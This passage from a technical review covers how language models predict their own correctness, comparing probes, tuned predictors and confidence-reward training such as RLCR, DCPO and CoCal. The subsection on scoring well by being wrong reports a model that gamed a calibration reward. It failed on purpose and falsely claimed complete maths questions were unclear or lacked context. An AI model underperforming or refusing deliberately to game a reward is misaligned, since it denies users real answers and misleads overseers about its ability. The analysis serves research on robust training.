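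The frozen probe also did poorly in another control. Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence embeddings from two general-purpose text models, which had no access to LLaMA-2's or Mistral's hidden states. On open-ended MMLU, these classifiers were competitive with the frozen probe for both models. The probe therefore got little information about the model's own errors from the last layer beyond what the text alone supplied, though the layer may have contained more.

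The frozen states may still contain the information, because the probe read only the last layer. That layer is closest to the next-token prediction, so information irrelevant to the next word may be hardest to find there. Larger frozen heads such as Gnosis do much better than a small network on one token, so part of the advantage that Kapoor and colleagues found may come from a weak baseline.

LoRA + Prompt also differs from the frozen probe in both its weights and its way of asking whether an answer is correct. Plain LoRA separates these two changes because it keeps the probe's head and changes only the backbone. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that both changes matter, so training the weights explains only part of the gap between the probe and the best predictor.

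Kapoor and colleagues' results also don't cover joint training, because the tuned model in their experiments never had to answer a question. They acknowledge this, and expect that training one model both to answer questions and to predict whether its answers are correct would create "a challenging online learning problem where the correctness labels evolve during training."

### Self-knowledge or a second opinion

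Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did. This is a reason to doubt that a tuned copy's success at predicting the original model's mistakes shows self-knowledge. If the tuned copy of LLaMA-2 relied mainly on information that exists only in LLaMA-2's own states, Mistral should have done worse.

This is probably because Mistral is the stronger model. A predictor that sees the answer can check it against what it has learned, so a model that has learned more will catch more mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar when they asked models of different sizes to judge answers without any training for the task. Larger models were better judges, whichever model had written the answer.

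*Generalized Correctness Models* reports the same pattern for two much larger models, each tuned to predict both its own correctness and the other's. Qwen2.5-72B, which gets 83.5% on MMLU, predicted the correctness of either model's answers better than Llama3-70B, which gets 78.3%. A second version of the experiment hid the answers, so that knowing the right one would help less. The two models were then about equally good, with accuracies of 77.6% for Llama predicting itself and 78.2% for Qwen. But this test could easily miss a real difference, because Llama is right on about 78% of the questions, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate on its answers.

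A more sensitive method is to look only at questions where two models differ. Kadavath and colleagues did this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. They tuned each model on its own results and then compared the average scores:

| Predictor | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
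| B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each predictor gave higher scores to the questions that its own model could answer, a small but real effect of about six percentage points. Each model was then trained to predict the other's results. Starting from B predicted B's results better than starting from A did (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.846), but the starting point made no difference for predicting A's results.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the same idea to frozen probes. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using hidden states computed from the question alone. These states came from the model itself, another model or a text-embedding model. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage. But these models agree in being right or wrong on about 80% of factual questions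 and 75% of maths questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success usually predicts another's.

When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed, probes on a model's own states did better on factual questions, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They still had no advantage on maths. The factual gap grew in the later layers, which the team thinks reflects the model retrieving particular facts from memory. That would explain why the advantage was limited to factual questions, since whether a model has memorised a date depends on its training, while a hard calculation is hard for most models.

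The disagreement test is good evidence that model-specific information exists, but it exaggerates how much that information matters in practice. When the models disagree, the other model is wrong whenever the first is right, so any information in its states about its own success is misleading about the first model's success. In ordinary use, where the models mostly agree, model-specific information added little.

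Results on other kinds of self-knowledge are also mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) found no sign of privileged access in 21 open models asked about grammar and word prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior better than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. Neither result is about correctness, so neither settles the question here.

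For gating, it doesn't matter whether a good score comes from self-knowledge or from a second opinion, but it does affect which model to tune. If the score depends mostly on general knowledge, a copy of the answering model is not an especially good choice, because it lacks the same facts as the original. If the original has learned a wrong date, the copy has too, and it can at best learn that the original is often wrong about dates. A stronger model might recognise the error, but it would use more compute per answer.

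One predictor can also serve several models. *Generalized Correctness Models* describes a Qwen3-8B predictor tuned on graded MMLU answers from eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy tuned only on Qwen3-8B's answers. The general predictor had more training data, which may account for the difference. Even so, any advantage the copy had from concentrating on Qwen3-8B's mistakes was too small to close the gap.

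### Newer models

Tuning still helps on newer models, but by very different amounts. The same eight-model predictor scored 0.849 on Llama3-70B's answers, compared with 0.584 from asking Llama3-70B whether its answer was correct. On answers from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model the predictor was not trained on, the predictor scored 0.877 and asking the model scored 0.861. A strong model may already judge its own answers well enough that tuning a predictor adds little.

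*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) compares frozen probes with the tuning method of Kapoor and colleagues on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. For Llama-3.1-8B, the tuned predictor had an AUROC of 0.573, while three frozen probes had AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.503. Tuning also cut the ECE from about 0.40 to 0.215. On another model, the tuned predictor's AUROC was 0.499, no better than guessing, and its ECE of 0.380 was worse than the 0.236 of a P(IK) predictor.

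Joint training scored 0.573, only slightly better than the frozen probe's 0.50, which is chance level. The frozen states probably did contain useful information, since Gnosis scored 0.80 on MMLU-Pro with a frozen Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters. Gnosis used a different model and different training data, so its score isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that a probe on a frozen model can do better than chance.

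*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines tuning and probing, mainly on Qwen 3.5 models. It first tunes the model with LoRA so that its hidden states predict correctness both at the end of the question and at the end of the answer. This makes the information easier to read with ordinary logistic-regression probes, which are then fitted to the tuned model's states. The method uses the probe at the end of the question to decide whether a way of answering is worth trying, and the probe at the end of the answer to decide whether to accept the answer, try a slower method or pass the question to a person.

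With a four-billion-parameter model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, this system answered 85.7% correctly in an average of 33 seconds. Reasoning at length on every question gave 86.2% in 81 seconds. In five of six comparisons with three other confidence signals, using the system's scores to decide when to decline a question left fewer wrong answers. None of those three signals was a probe on the untuned model, so the comparison can't be used to tell how much the tuning contributed.

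HARISSA uses the same tuned weights to answer questions and to produce the states that its probes read, whereas the predictors of Kapoor and colleagues keep a separate model for answering. HARISSA's correctness loss can therefore affect the answers users see. The high accuracy on MedQA suggests that the loss did little damage there, but that accuracy also reflects good decisions about when to reason. Comparing accuracy on the same questions before and after tuning, with reasoning turned off both times, would separate the two effects.

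## Learning confidence while the model is still being trained

Kapoor and colleagues expected outdated correctness labels to make joint training difficult. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers largely avoids this problem, because at every step the model writes new answers to a batch of questions and a program called a verifier compares each one with the reference. The grade becomes the reward, and it can also serve as an up-to-date correctness label without any extra grading.

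The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model samples a group of answers, often eight. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − m)/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and the tokens of answers with negative advantages less likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident error costs no more than a hesitant guess. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths. Its average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it solved only about 40% of them.

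Researchers have used the grades to train confidence in two ways. One makes the reward depend partly on confidence, so the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. The other leaves the reinforcement learning unchanged and trains a separate head on the answers it generates.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The method that later work most often uses as a baseline is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. It has no added head. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

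R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, used as a penalty. With a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01.

It might seem that the two terms must pull against each other, but the best strategy satisfies both. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected penalty is smallest when q = p, and it then equals p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

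p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, along with its true probability of being right.

Damani and colleagues prove a more general version for rewards of the form λz − S(q, z), where λ is the weight on correctness and S is any proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. The result holds if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic loss, the difference grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no λ is large enough.

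The theorem describes the best possible strategy, but training may not reach it. If the model states a confidence of q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, a difference of 2q. At a confidence of 0.1, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the plain reward. This could slow learning on hard questions, where a well-calibrated confidence is low. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, can restore some of the difference, but Damani and colleagues leave that step out.

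They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In separate runs they trained on 15,000 maths problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with the plain reward and then fitted two predictors after training. One was a linear probe on the final layer, and the other was a second Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned as a classifier on the first model's graded answers. This classifier is close to a tuned copy, except that it starts from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

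| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Maths accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL model, asked | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

RLCR's accuracy was within a point of plain reinforcement learning in both cases, which supports the claim that the calibration term does little harm. Its calibration was at least as good as the classifier's, and it didn't need a second large model. It did less well at ranking answers. The classifier ranked them much better on maths, and on HotpotQA the average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, had the highest AUROC at 0.72. The linear probe did badly, but it was much simpler than frozen heads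 such as Gnosis.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward, and a smaller part came from the written analysis. Prompting the plain model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

On six datasets outside the training data, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model writes out reasoning about its uncertainty, its confidence has to adjust as its ability changes during training, and the confidence can draw on the same internal representations as the answer. A head with its own weights could also learn from a model whose ability is changing, so the second reason is not an argument for sharing weights.

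In one variant, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before RLCR training on maths. This raised the AUROC on maths to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for plain reinforcement learning and 50.9% for RLCR without the extra step. They suspect that the fine-tuning caused forgetting, in which case the calibration reward was not the main cause of the lower accuracy.

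### How a model can score well by being wrong

RLCR's correctness term is essential. With only the Brier penalty, the expected reward of a calibrated model is −p(1 − p):

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column is highest at both ends. It is hard for the model to make sure it succeeds, but it can easily make sure it fails by writing something obviously wrong, and then give a confidence of 0. A model with a 60% chance of success would raise its expected reward from −0.24 to 0 by failing on purpose.

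A small correctness term is not enough to prevent this. With weight λ on correctness, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p² − (1 − λ)p, which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, failing deliberately earns more expected reward than an honest attempt on any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw a model do something like this in *Confidence Before Answering*. Their models write a confidence before the answer, and the target for that confidence is the share of the group's answers that are correct. In one experiment, they first trained a model for correctness and then trained it only on the confidence reward. The confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When asked to find x so that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) are parallel, the model gave a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that it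 needed more context, although the question is complete and the answer is −2. On a routine trigonometry exercise, it gave a confidence of 0.005 and wrote that the instruction was unclear.

A model can increase this reward by refusing to answer, because refusing makes its success rate easy to predict. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, but cannot tell which are which. Its best single confidence is 0.6, which gives a squared error of 0.09 on every question. If it refuses every question instead, it can give a confidence of 0 each time and have no error.

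A supervised head has no such incentive, because each answer and its label are fixed before the head learns from them. If the head gives a wrong answer a score of 0.6, the squared error is 0.36, and the only way to reduce it is to lower the score. Even if the head's gradient reached the backbone, the loss would not reward writing a worse answer. The gradient would change how the backbone represents the recorded answer, which might damage later answers by accident. In reinforcement learning, however, the confidence reward can make an answer more likely because its failure was easy to predict.

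Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem by rewarding correctness throughout, as RLCR does, or by rewarding answer and confidence tokens separately. Li and colleagues' main method, CoCA, trains the model to answer and to state its confidence at the same time, applying the correctness reward only to the answer tokens and the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens. Ma and colleagues designed their method, DCPO, after proving that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. DCPO separates the rewards in the same way but puts the confidence after the answer. In both methods, the two rewards still update the same weights.

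Even with separate rewards, CoCA's maths accuracy was 1.7 to 2.6 points below that of plain reinforcement learning across three Qwen2.5 models, and the smallest model's accuracy on code fell from 57.2% to 46.7%. In another comparison, a single combined reward for the whole response gave higher maths accuracy than separate rewards (52.8% against 49.9%) but a lower AUROC on code (0.52 against 0.74).

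CoCA's confidence had a higher AUROC than a frozen probe's in eight of nine combinations of model and subject. The exception was the largest model on maths, the subject of the training data, where the probe scored 0.84 and CoCA 0.71. The probe was a two-layer network and, like CoCA, used only the question.

### A separate head that learns from the same answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, argue that confidence does not need reinforcement learning at all. Finding good reasoning requires trial and error, but once the verifier has graded an answer, predicting the grade is an ordinary supervised problem. Their method, CoCal (companion confidence calibration), works as follows:

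1. Train the language model with ordinary GRPO for 120 steps on maths problems. Each step uses 256 questions with eight answers each, giving 245,760 graded answers in total.
2. For each answer, save the final layer's hidden state at the last token and the average of that layer's hidden states over the whole answer. For Qwen3-8B, the two vectors together have 8,192 entries. Discard answers that hit the length limit.
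3. Label each answer 1 or 0 according to the verifier. In a second version, a correct answer gets the share of its group that was correct, and a wrong answer still gets 0.
4. Train a network with four hidden layers to predict the labels, minimising the squared error. Replay the saved examples in the order in which the language model produced them, so the head starts with early answers and finishes with recent ones.
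5. Use the head to score the finished model's answers.

CoCal trains its head after the language model has finished training, but the result approximates a predictor trained alongside the model. Nothing passes from the head back to the language model, so training the head later cannot affect the model. The head takes about 15 seconds to train and adds 0.2 milliseconds per answer.

Ni and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on four small sets from the AMC and AIME competitions. These are averages over the five sets, with CoCal and the post-hoc head trained on 1-or-0 labels:

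| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| Plain RL model, asked for its confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| Post-hoc head | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| CoCal | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |

The last row shows results for self-consistency, which samples ten answers to the same question and scores an answer by the share that agree with it. It ranks answers slightly better than CoCal, but generating ten answers took 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.37 seconds for one.

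Only the last three methods score the same answers, so only their AUROCs are directly comparable. CoCal cannot change the plain RL model's accuracy of 63.8%, so it is ten points ahead of RLCR and five ahead of DCPO only because those two methods lost accuracy.

### The accuracy cost of sharing weights

Part of the loss in accuracy came from the output format. Asking the plain RL model to write a confidence, with no further training, lowered its accuracy from 63.8% to 60.2%. Ma and colleagues found a similar drop, from 60.4% to 57.4%. RLCR and DCPO train the model to use this format, so the format may reduce its accuracy less. Even so, a comparison with a model that writes no confidence is still likely to overstate the harm from sharing weights.

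The size of the accuracy loss also depends heavily on a small number of test questions. On MATH500, RLCR scored 85.6% and the plain model 86.0%. On the 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, they scored 63.5% and 85.8%. The four small test sets contain 145 questions in total but make up four-fifths of the average. CoCal's figures are averages over five random seeds, but only the head varies between seeds, so they do not show how much the language model's accuracy would vary between training runs.

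The drop was much smaller with Qwen3-14B. RLCR scored 0.3 to 2.0 points below the plain model on MATH500, both AIME sets and the 2023 AMC problems.

Two other groups have trained RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3-8B. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, averaged three training runs of each method. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used eight maths test sets. The studies differ in their tests and training settings, so only figures within a row are comparable:

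| Study and task | Plain RL | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ni and colleagues, maths | 63.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Fan and colleagues, maths | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

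RLCR lost ten points of accuracy in the experiments of Ni and colleagues, but elsewhere its results ranged from a loss of about four points to a gain of one. DCPO lost five points in the same experiments, but in the other four comparisons it was at most half a point below plain reinforcement learning. A large loss is therefore not typical of shared weights. RLCR still risks lowering accuracy, and developers should measure the effect on their own tasks.

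Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO (from "confidence readout"), is stronger evidence that sharing can be harmless. It sets aside two tokens, H and L, and computes the confidence from the raw scores, z_H and z_L, that the model gives them as possible next tokens:

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

CREDO trains the model's answers with reinforcement learning and trains its confidence, c, directly with a squared-error loss. The target for c is halfway between the answer's own grade and the group's success rate. The gradient of this loss also updates the weights that produce the answers, so CREDO is joint training with a supervised confidence loss.

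In one run, CREDO reached 75.3% on maths, well above the 70.6% average for plain reinforcement learning. But CREDO gives more weight to answers whose grades differ most from the predicted confidence, which itself helps the model learn to answer. Without that weighting, a single run scored 72.1% on maths and 57.2% on code, against averages of 70.6% and 58.1% for plain reinforcement learning. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they don't suggest that learning confidence during training generally lowers accuracy. A direct test would train CREDO with and without a stop-gradient before the confidence calculation, but none of these studies included one.

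### Confidence in words and from hidden states

Another difference is that RLCR samples its confidence as a number in text, while CoCal computes it from hidden states. A lower AUROC for RLCR could therefore come from the sampling, even if the shared weights hold the same information.

Fan and colleagues tested this without retraining any models. Instead of using the one number each model wrote, they averaged the numbers it could have written, weighting each by its probability. On maths, AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR and from 0.848 to 0.858 for DCPO. For the plain RL model, which had no confidence training, it rose from 0.775 to 0.864. Sampling a single number had evidently lost information available in the models. But sampling did not explain the poor calibration, because the plain model's ECE hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.192.

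Written confidences also tend to cluster on a few values, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. Wang and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, three models gave a confidence below 0.5 to fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it learns only from values that the model samples. If the model almost never writes 0.3, training rarely reinforces that value, even when it would get a higher reward. Ni and colleagues also found clustering after training, with more than 99% of RLCR's confidences on the 2024 AMC problems falling in the lowest or highest of ten bins.

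Wang and colleagues reduce the clustering with CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and replace the confidence in each with a target halfway between the answer's grade and the question's success rate. They then balance the data so that every target appears equally often. The model learns confidences from all the answers but reasoning only from the correct ones. Starting RLCR from this model raised its AUROC on maths from 0.824 to 0.863 and its accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%. The weights were shared in both cases, so sharing did not cause the part of RLCR's weakness that CalibSFT removed.

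### Learning from earlier mistakes

The post-hoc head of Ni and colleagues provides a cleaner comparison with CoCal, because both heads take hidden states as input and neither changes the backbone. The post-hoc head has the same design and labels as CoCal's, but it is trained only on the finished model's answers, in shuffled order. Ni and colleagues sampled these new answers from the same questions, with the same number per question. Generating them took 14 hours on one GPU, while CoCal reused existing answers.

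CoCal had better ECE and AUROC than the post-hoc head, even though the post-hoc head is trained on exactly the model it will be used with. Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight amounts of training data, and CoCal did better on both measures in seven of them. They point out that CoCal's data contain more wrong answers, because the model makes more mistakes early in training. Training on more mistakes may keep the head from becoming overconfident. The head also transfers well between training stages, which suggests that the older hidden states are still useful.

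CoCal's higher average AUROC on maths depends on MATH500, where it scored 0.912 and the post-hoc head scored 0.754. On the four small competition sets, the post-hoc head averaged slightly higher, at 0.90 to CoCal's 0.89. MATH500 is by far the largest set, so its result deserves more weight than any of the others.

The results on factual questions are more consistent. Ni and colleagues tested the maths-trained heads on five sets of factual questions, on which all the models had an average accuracy of about 31%. The version of CoCal trained with group success rates had an average AUROC of 0.725 and an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.651 and 0.176 for the post-hoc head, 0.666 and 0.354 for RLCR, and 0.624 and 0.483 for DCPO. Self-consistency again ranked answers slightly better than CoCal, with an AUROC of 0.739, but its ECE was 0.322.

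This is good evidence that answers from earlier in training are worth keeping, but weaker evidence against post-hoc heads, which can do well with suitable inputs. Ma and colleagues concluded that post-hoc calibration cannot repair the overconfidence that reinforcement learning causes, after their classifier averaged an AUROC of only 0.575 on maths. But that classifier used statistics about token probabilities, whereas the post-hoc head of Ni and colleagues used hidden states from the same kind of model, also after reinforcement learning, and reached 0.872. Training a post-hoc head on harder questions, or on answers from a few saved checkpoints, would also give it more mistakes to learn from and might close much of the remaining gap with CoCal.

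## How two objectives interfere in shared weights

RLCR and DCPO lost accuracy in some experiments, for several possible reasons. Writing a confidence changes the output format, and a reward that depends on confidence can favour wrong answers. There may also be gradient interference, in which answering and predicting correctness push the same weights in opposing directions. Gradient interference matters most when choosing between a frozen probe and joint training, because a better format or reward would not remove it.

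### The effect of one joint step

Write g_task for the gradient of L_task with respect to the shared weights θ, and g_correct for the gradient of L_correct with respect to the same weights. With the loss weight γ at 1, a joint step of size η changes the weights by

Δθ = −η(g_task + g_correct)

For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient with Δθ. The two losses therefore change by

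ΔL_correct ≈ −η·g_correct·(g_task + g_correct) = −η(‖g_correct‖² + g_task·g_correct)

ΔL_task ≈ −η·g_task·(g_task + g_correct) = −η(‖g_task‖² + g_task·g_correct)

The squared gradient lengths are the progress each objective would make alone. The cross term, g_task·g_correct, appears in both lines. Each objective helps the other when this term is positive, and undoes some of the other's progress when it is negative, meaning the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

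If a backbone has only two shared weights, with g_task = (2, 0), g_correct = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1, the cross term is −2. Training on the task alone would lower the task loss by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, but the joint step lowers it by only 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2. The joint step in the shared weights leaves the correctness loss unchanged, since −0.1 × (2 − 2) = 0.

Multiplying g_correct by a loss weight γ shifts the balance between the two:

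| Weight on g_correct in the backbone's update | Change in task loss | Change in correctness loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Only correctness-loss weights between 1 and 2 improve both losses, and none in the table improves the task loss as much as leaving the correctness loss out. The top row shows the effect of a stop-gradient on the backbone. The model learns the task at full speed, but the correctness loss rises by 0.2 because the hidden states the head reads have changed. A stop-gradient therefore prevents the head's training from affecting the answers, but the head still has to adapt as task training changes the hidden states.

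The two objectives do not conflict in the head's own weights, φ. L_task does not depend on φ, so its gradient there is zero and the cross term vanishes. A step on φ changes the correctness loss by about −η‖∇_φ L_correct‖², which is never positive. If that squared length were 3, the head's step would lower the correctness loss by 0.3, more than offsetting the rise of 0.2 in the top row. Part of the backbone can also avoid the conflict. If the head reads an intermediate layer, the backbone layers above that one receive no gradient from the head.

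### When a conflict does damage

A negative cross term is not harmful in itself. At γ = 1, the sum of the two losses in the example still falls by 0.2, and a small enough joint step always lowers the weighted sum unless the two gradients cancel. Yu, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) that conflict does harm when it is combined with high curvature and a large difference in gradient size.

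The first condition lets one objective dominate. If g_correct were a tenth as long, at (−0.1, 0.1), the joint step would lower the task loss by 0.38 and raise the correctness loss by 0.018. The gradients' sizes depend partly on the choice of loss. *Loss Prediction* (2021) added a head to a speech recogniser to predict the recogniser's own loss. With a squared error, the head's loss was on a different scale from the recogniser's, the gradients easily exploded and the head failed to converge. Switching to a loss that grows more slowly for large errors solved the problem.

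When curvature is high, the gradient changes quickly along the step, so the first-order estimate of the loss is too low. The correction is half the curvature times the squared length of the step. In the example, the joint step is (−0.1, −0.1), with a squared length of 0.02. If the correctness loss had a curvature of 20 in that direction, it would rise by 0.2, even though the first-order estimate of the change is zero. Halving η would cut this correction to a quarter but also slow learning.

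Yu and colleagues' remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before the step. When the cross term is negative, PCGrad replaces g_task with

g_task − (g_task·g_correct / ‖g_correct‖²)·g_correct

and treats g_correct in the same way with the roles swapped. Each new gradient is at right angles to the other original one. In the example they are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their sum, (1, 2), lowers the task loss by 0.2 and the correctness loss by 0.1. Part of that gain comes from taking a longer step. When the gradients do not conflict, PCGrad leaves them alone. On multi-task reinforcement learning problems, Yu and colleagues report an improvement of more than 30 percentage points over earlier approaches.

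PCGrad has two weaknesses that matter for a correctness head. First, it corrects the directions of the gradients but keeps the ratio of their lengths, as *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) proves. In that paper's example, one gradient is 3,400 times as long as the other, and after the projection the shorter one still contributes only about 0.03% of the update. Second, PCGrad changes almost nothing when the gradients are already nearly at right angles. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found this in models that both interpret and generate images, where PCGrad amounted to adding the two gradients.

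*Recon* (2023) reports that methods of this kind made conflicts only slightly rarer in some cases and more common in others. It instead proposes finding the layers where the gradients conflict most and giving each task its own copy of them. With a tuned copy, the separation is complete, because the predictor and the answering model share no trained weights.

### What DCPO's proof covers

Ma and colleagues argue that an overconfident model cannot avoid the conflict. Their proposition concerns a single question, to which the model can write many responses y, each with its own probability. R(y) is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and φ(y) is the model's confidence in the response, between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy on the question, A, is the average of R over the responses, and its confidence, C, is the average of φ.

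The proposition assumes that the model is overconfident (C > A) and that the calibration loss grows as C rises further above A. It also assumes that correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of the reward R and φ is positive. Under these assumptions, the direction that raises accuracy and the direction that improves calibration have a negative inner product.

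This is not the ordinary dot product. It is aᵀF⁻¹b, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the probabilities of the responses. The weighting makes the main step of the proof simple. Both A and C change only when probability moves from some responses to others, and the Fisher-weighted product of their gradients is exactly the covariance of R and φ. Improving the calibration of an overconfident model means lowering C, which reverses the sign:

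⟨∇accuracy, ∇calibration⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂C)·Cov(R, φ) < 0

Here ℓ is the calibration loss. Moving probability towards correct responses also moves it towards confident ones. This raises the average confidence, which is already too high.

The proof is incomplete, however, because it differentiates the calibration loss only with respect to confidence and holds accuracy fixed, while the other objective changes accuracy. Suppose a model writes a correct response 40% of the time, with confidence 0.9, and a wrong one 60% of the time, with confidence 0.7. Its accuracy is 0.4 and its average confidence is 0.78. If training moves ten percentage points of probability from the wrong response to the correct one, average confidence rises to 0.80, as the proposition predicts. But accuracy rises to 0.5, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.38 to 0.30.

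The example is typical. If the calibration loss is the squared gap (C − A)² and both C and A can change, the inner product becomes

2(C − A)·[Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

Because φ is between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance of R. For an overconfident model that meets the proposition's assumptions, the covariance is strictly smaller, so the product is positive and the two objectives agree. They conflict if the calibration loss treats accuracy as a fixed target, but not if the target changes with the model.

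Ma and colleagues report results consistent with this. Across five sets of maths problems, plain reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 46.4% to 57.4% when the model also wrote its confidence, and ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372. A measure that counts only overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for written confidence, but rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for confidence computed from token probabilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model more overconfident, but gains in accuracy do not always make calibration worse.

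The proposition is also limited by its Fisher weighting. Ordinary training uses ordinary gradients, usually rescaled by the optimiser, and two gradients can have a negative Fisher-weighted product and a positive dot product. The proposition therefore doesn't determine the sign of the cross term in a real training step.

The proposition also does not apply to a supervised head on hidden states. In the proposition, confidence is a property of the policy, the model's probabilities over responses, and changes only when those probabilities change. A head scores answers that are already written, so its score can fall without the response becoming less likely, and the covariance in the proof has no counterpart. The head's gradient may still conflict with the task gradient, depending on the network and the data.

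### What separating the rewards can fix

DCPO rewards the answer and the confidence separately. The confidence reward is −|c − t|, where c is the stated confidence and t is halfway between the answer's own grade and its group's success rate. If two of the group's eight answers are correct, t is 0.625 for a correct answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. DCPO normalises the two sets of rewards separately to get an advantage for each, then uses masks so that each advantage affects only its own tokens.

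The masks keep the model from earning reward by failing on purpose. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) introduced similar masks after a model trained on the sum of the two rewards did this.

But Ni and colleagues point out that both rewards still update the same weights, as in Li and colleagues' method, CoCA. The gradients can therefore conflict despite the masks.

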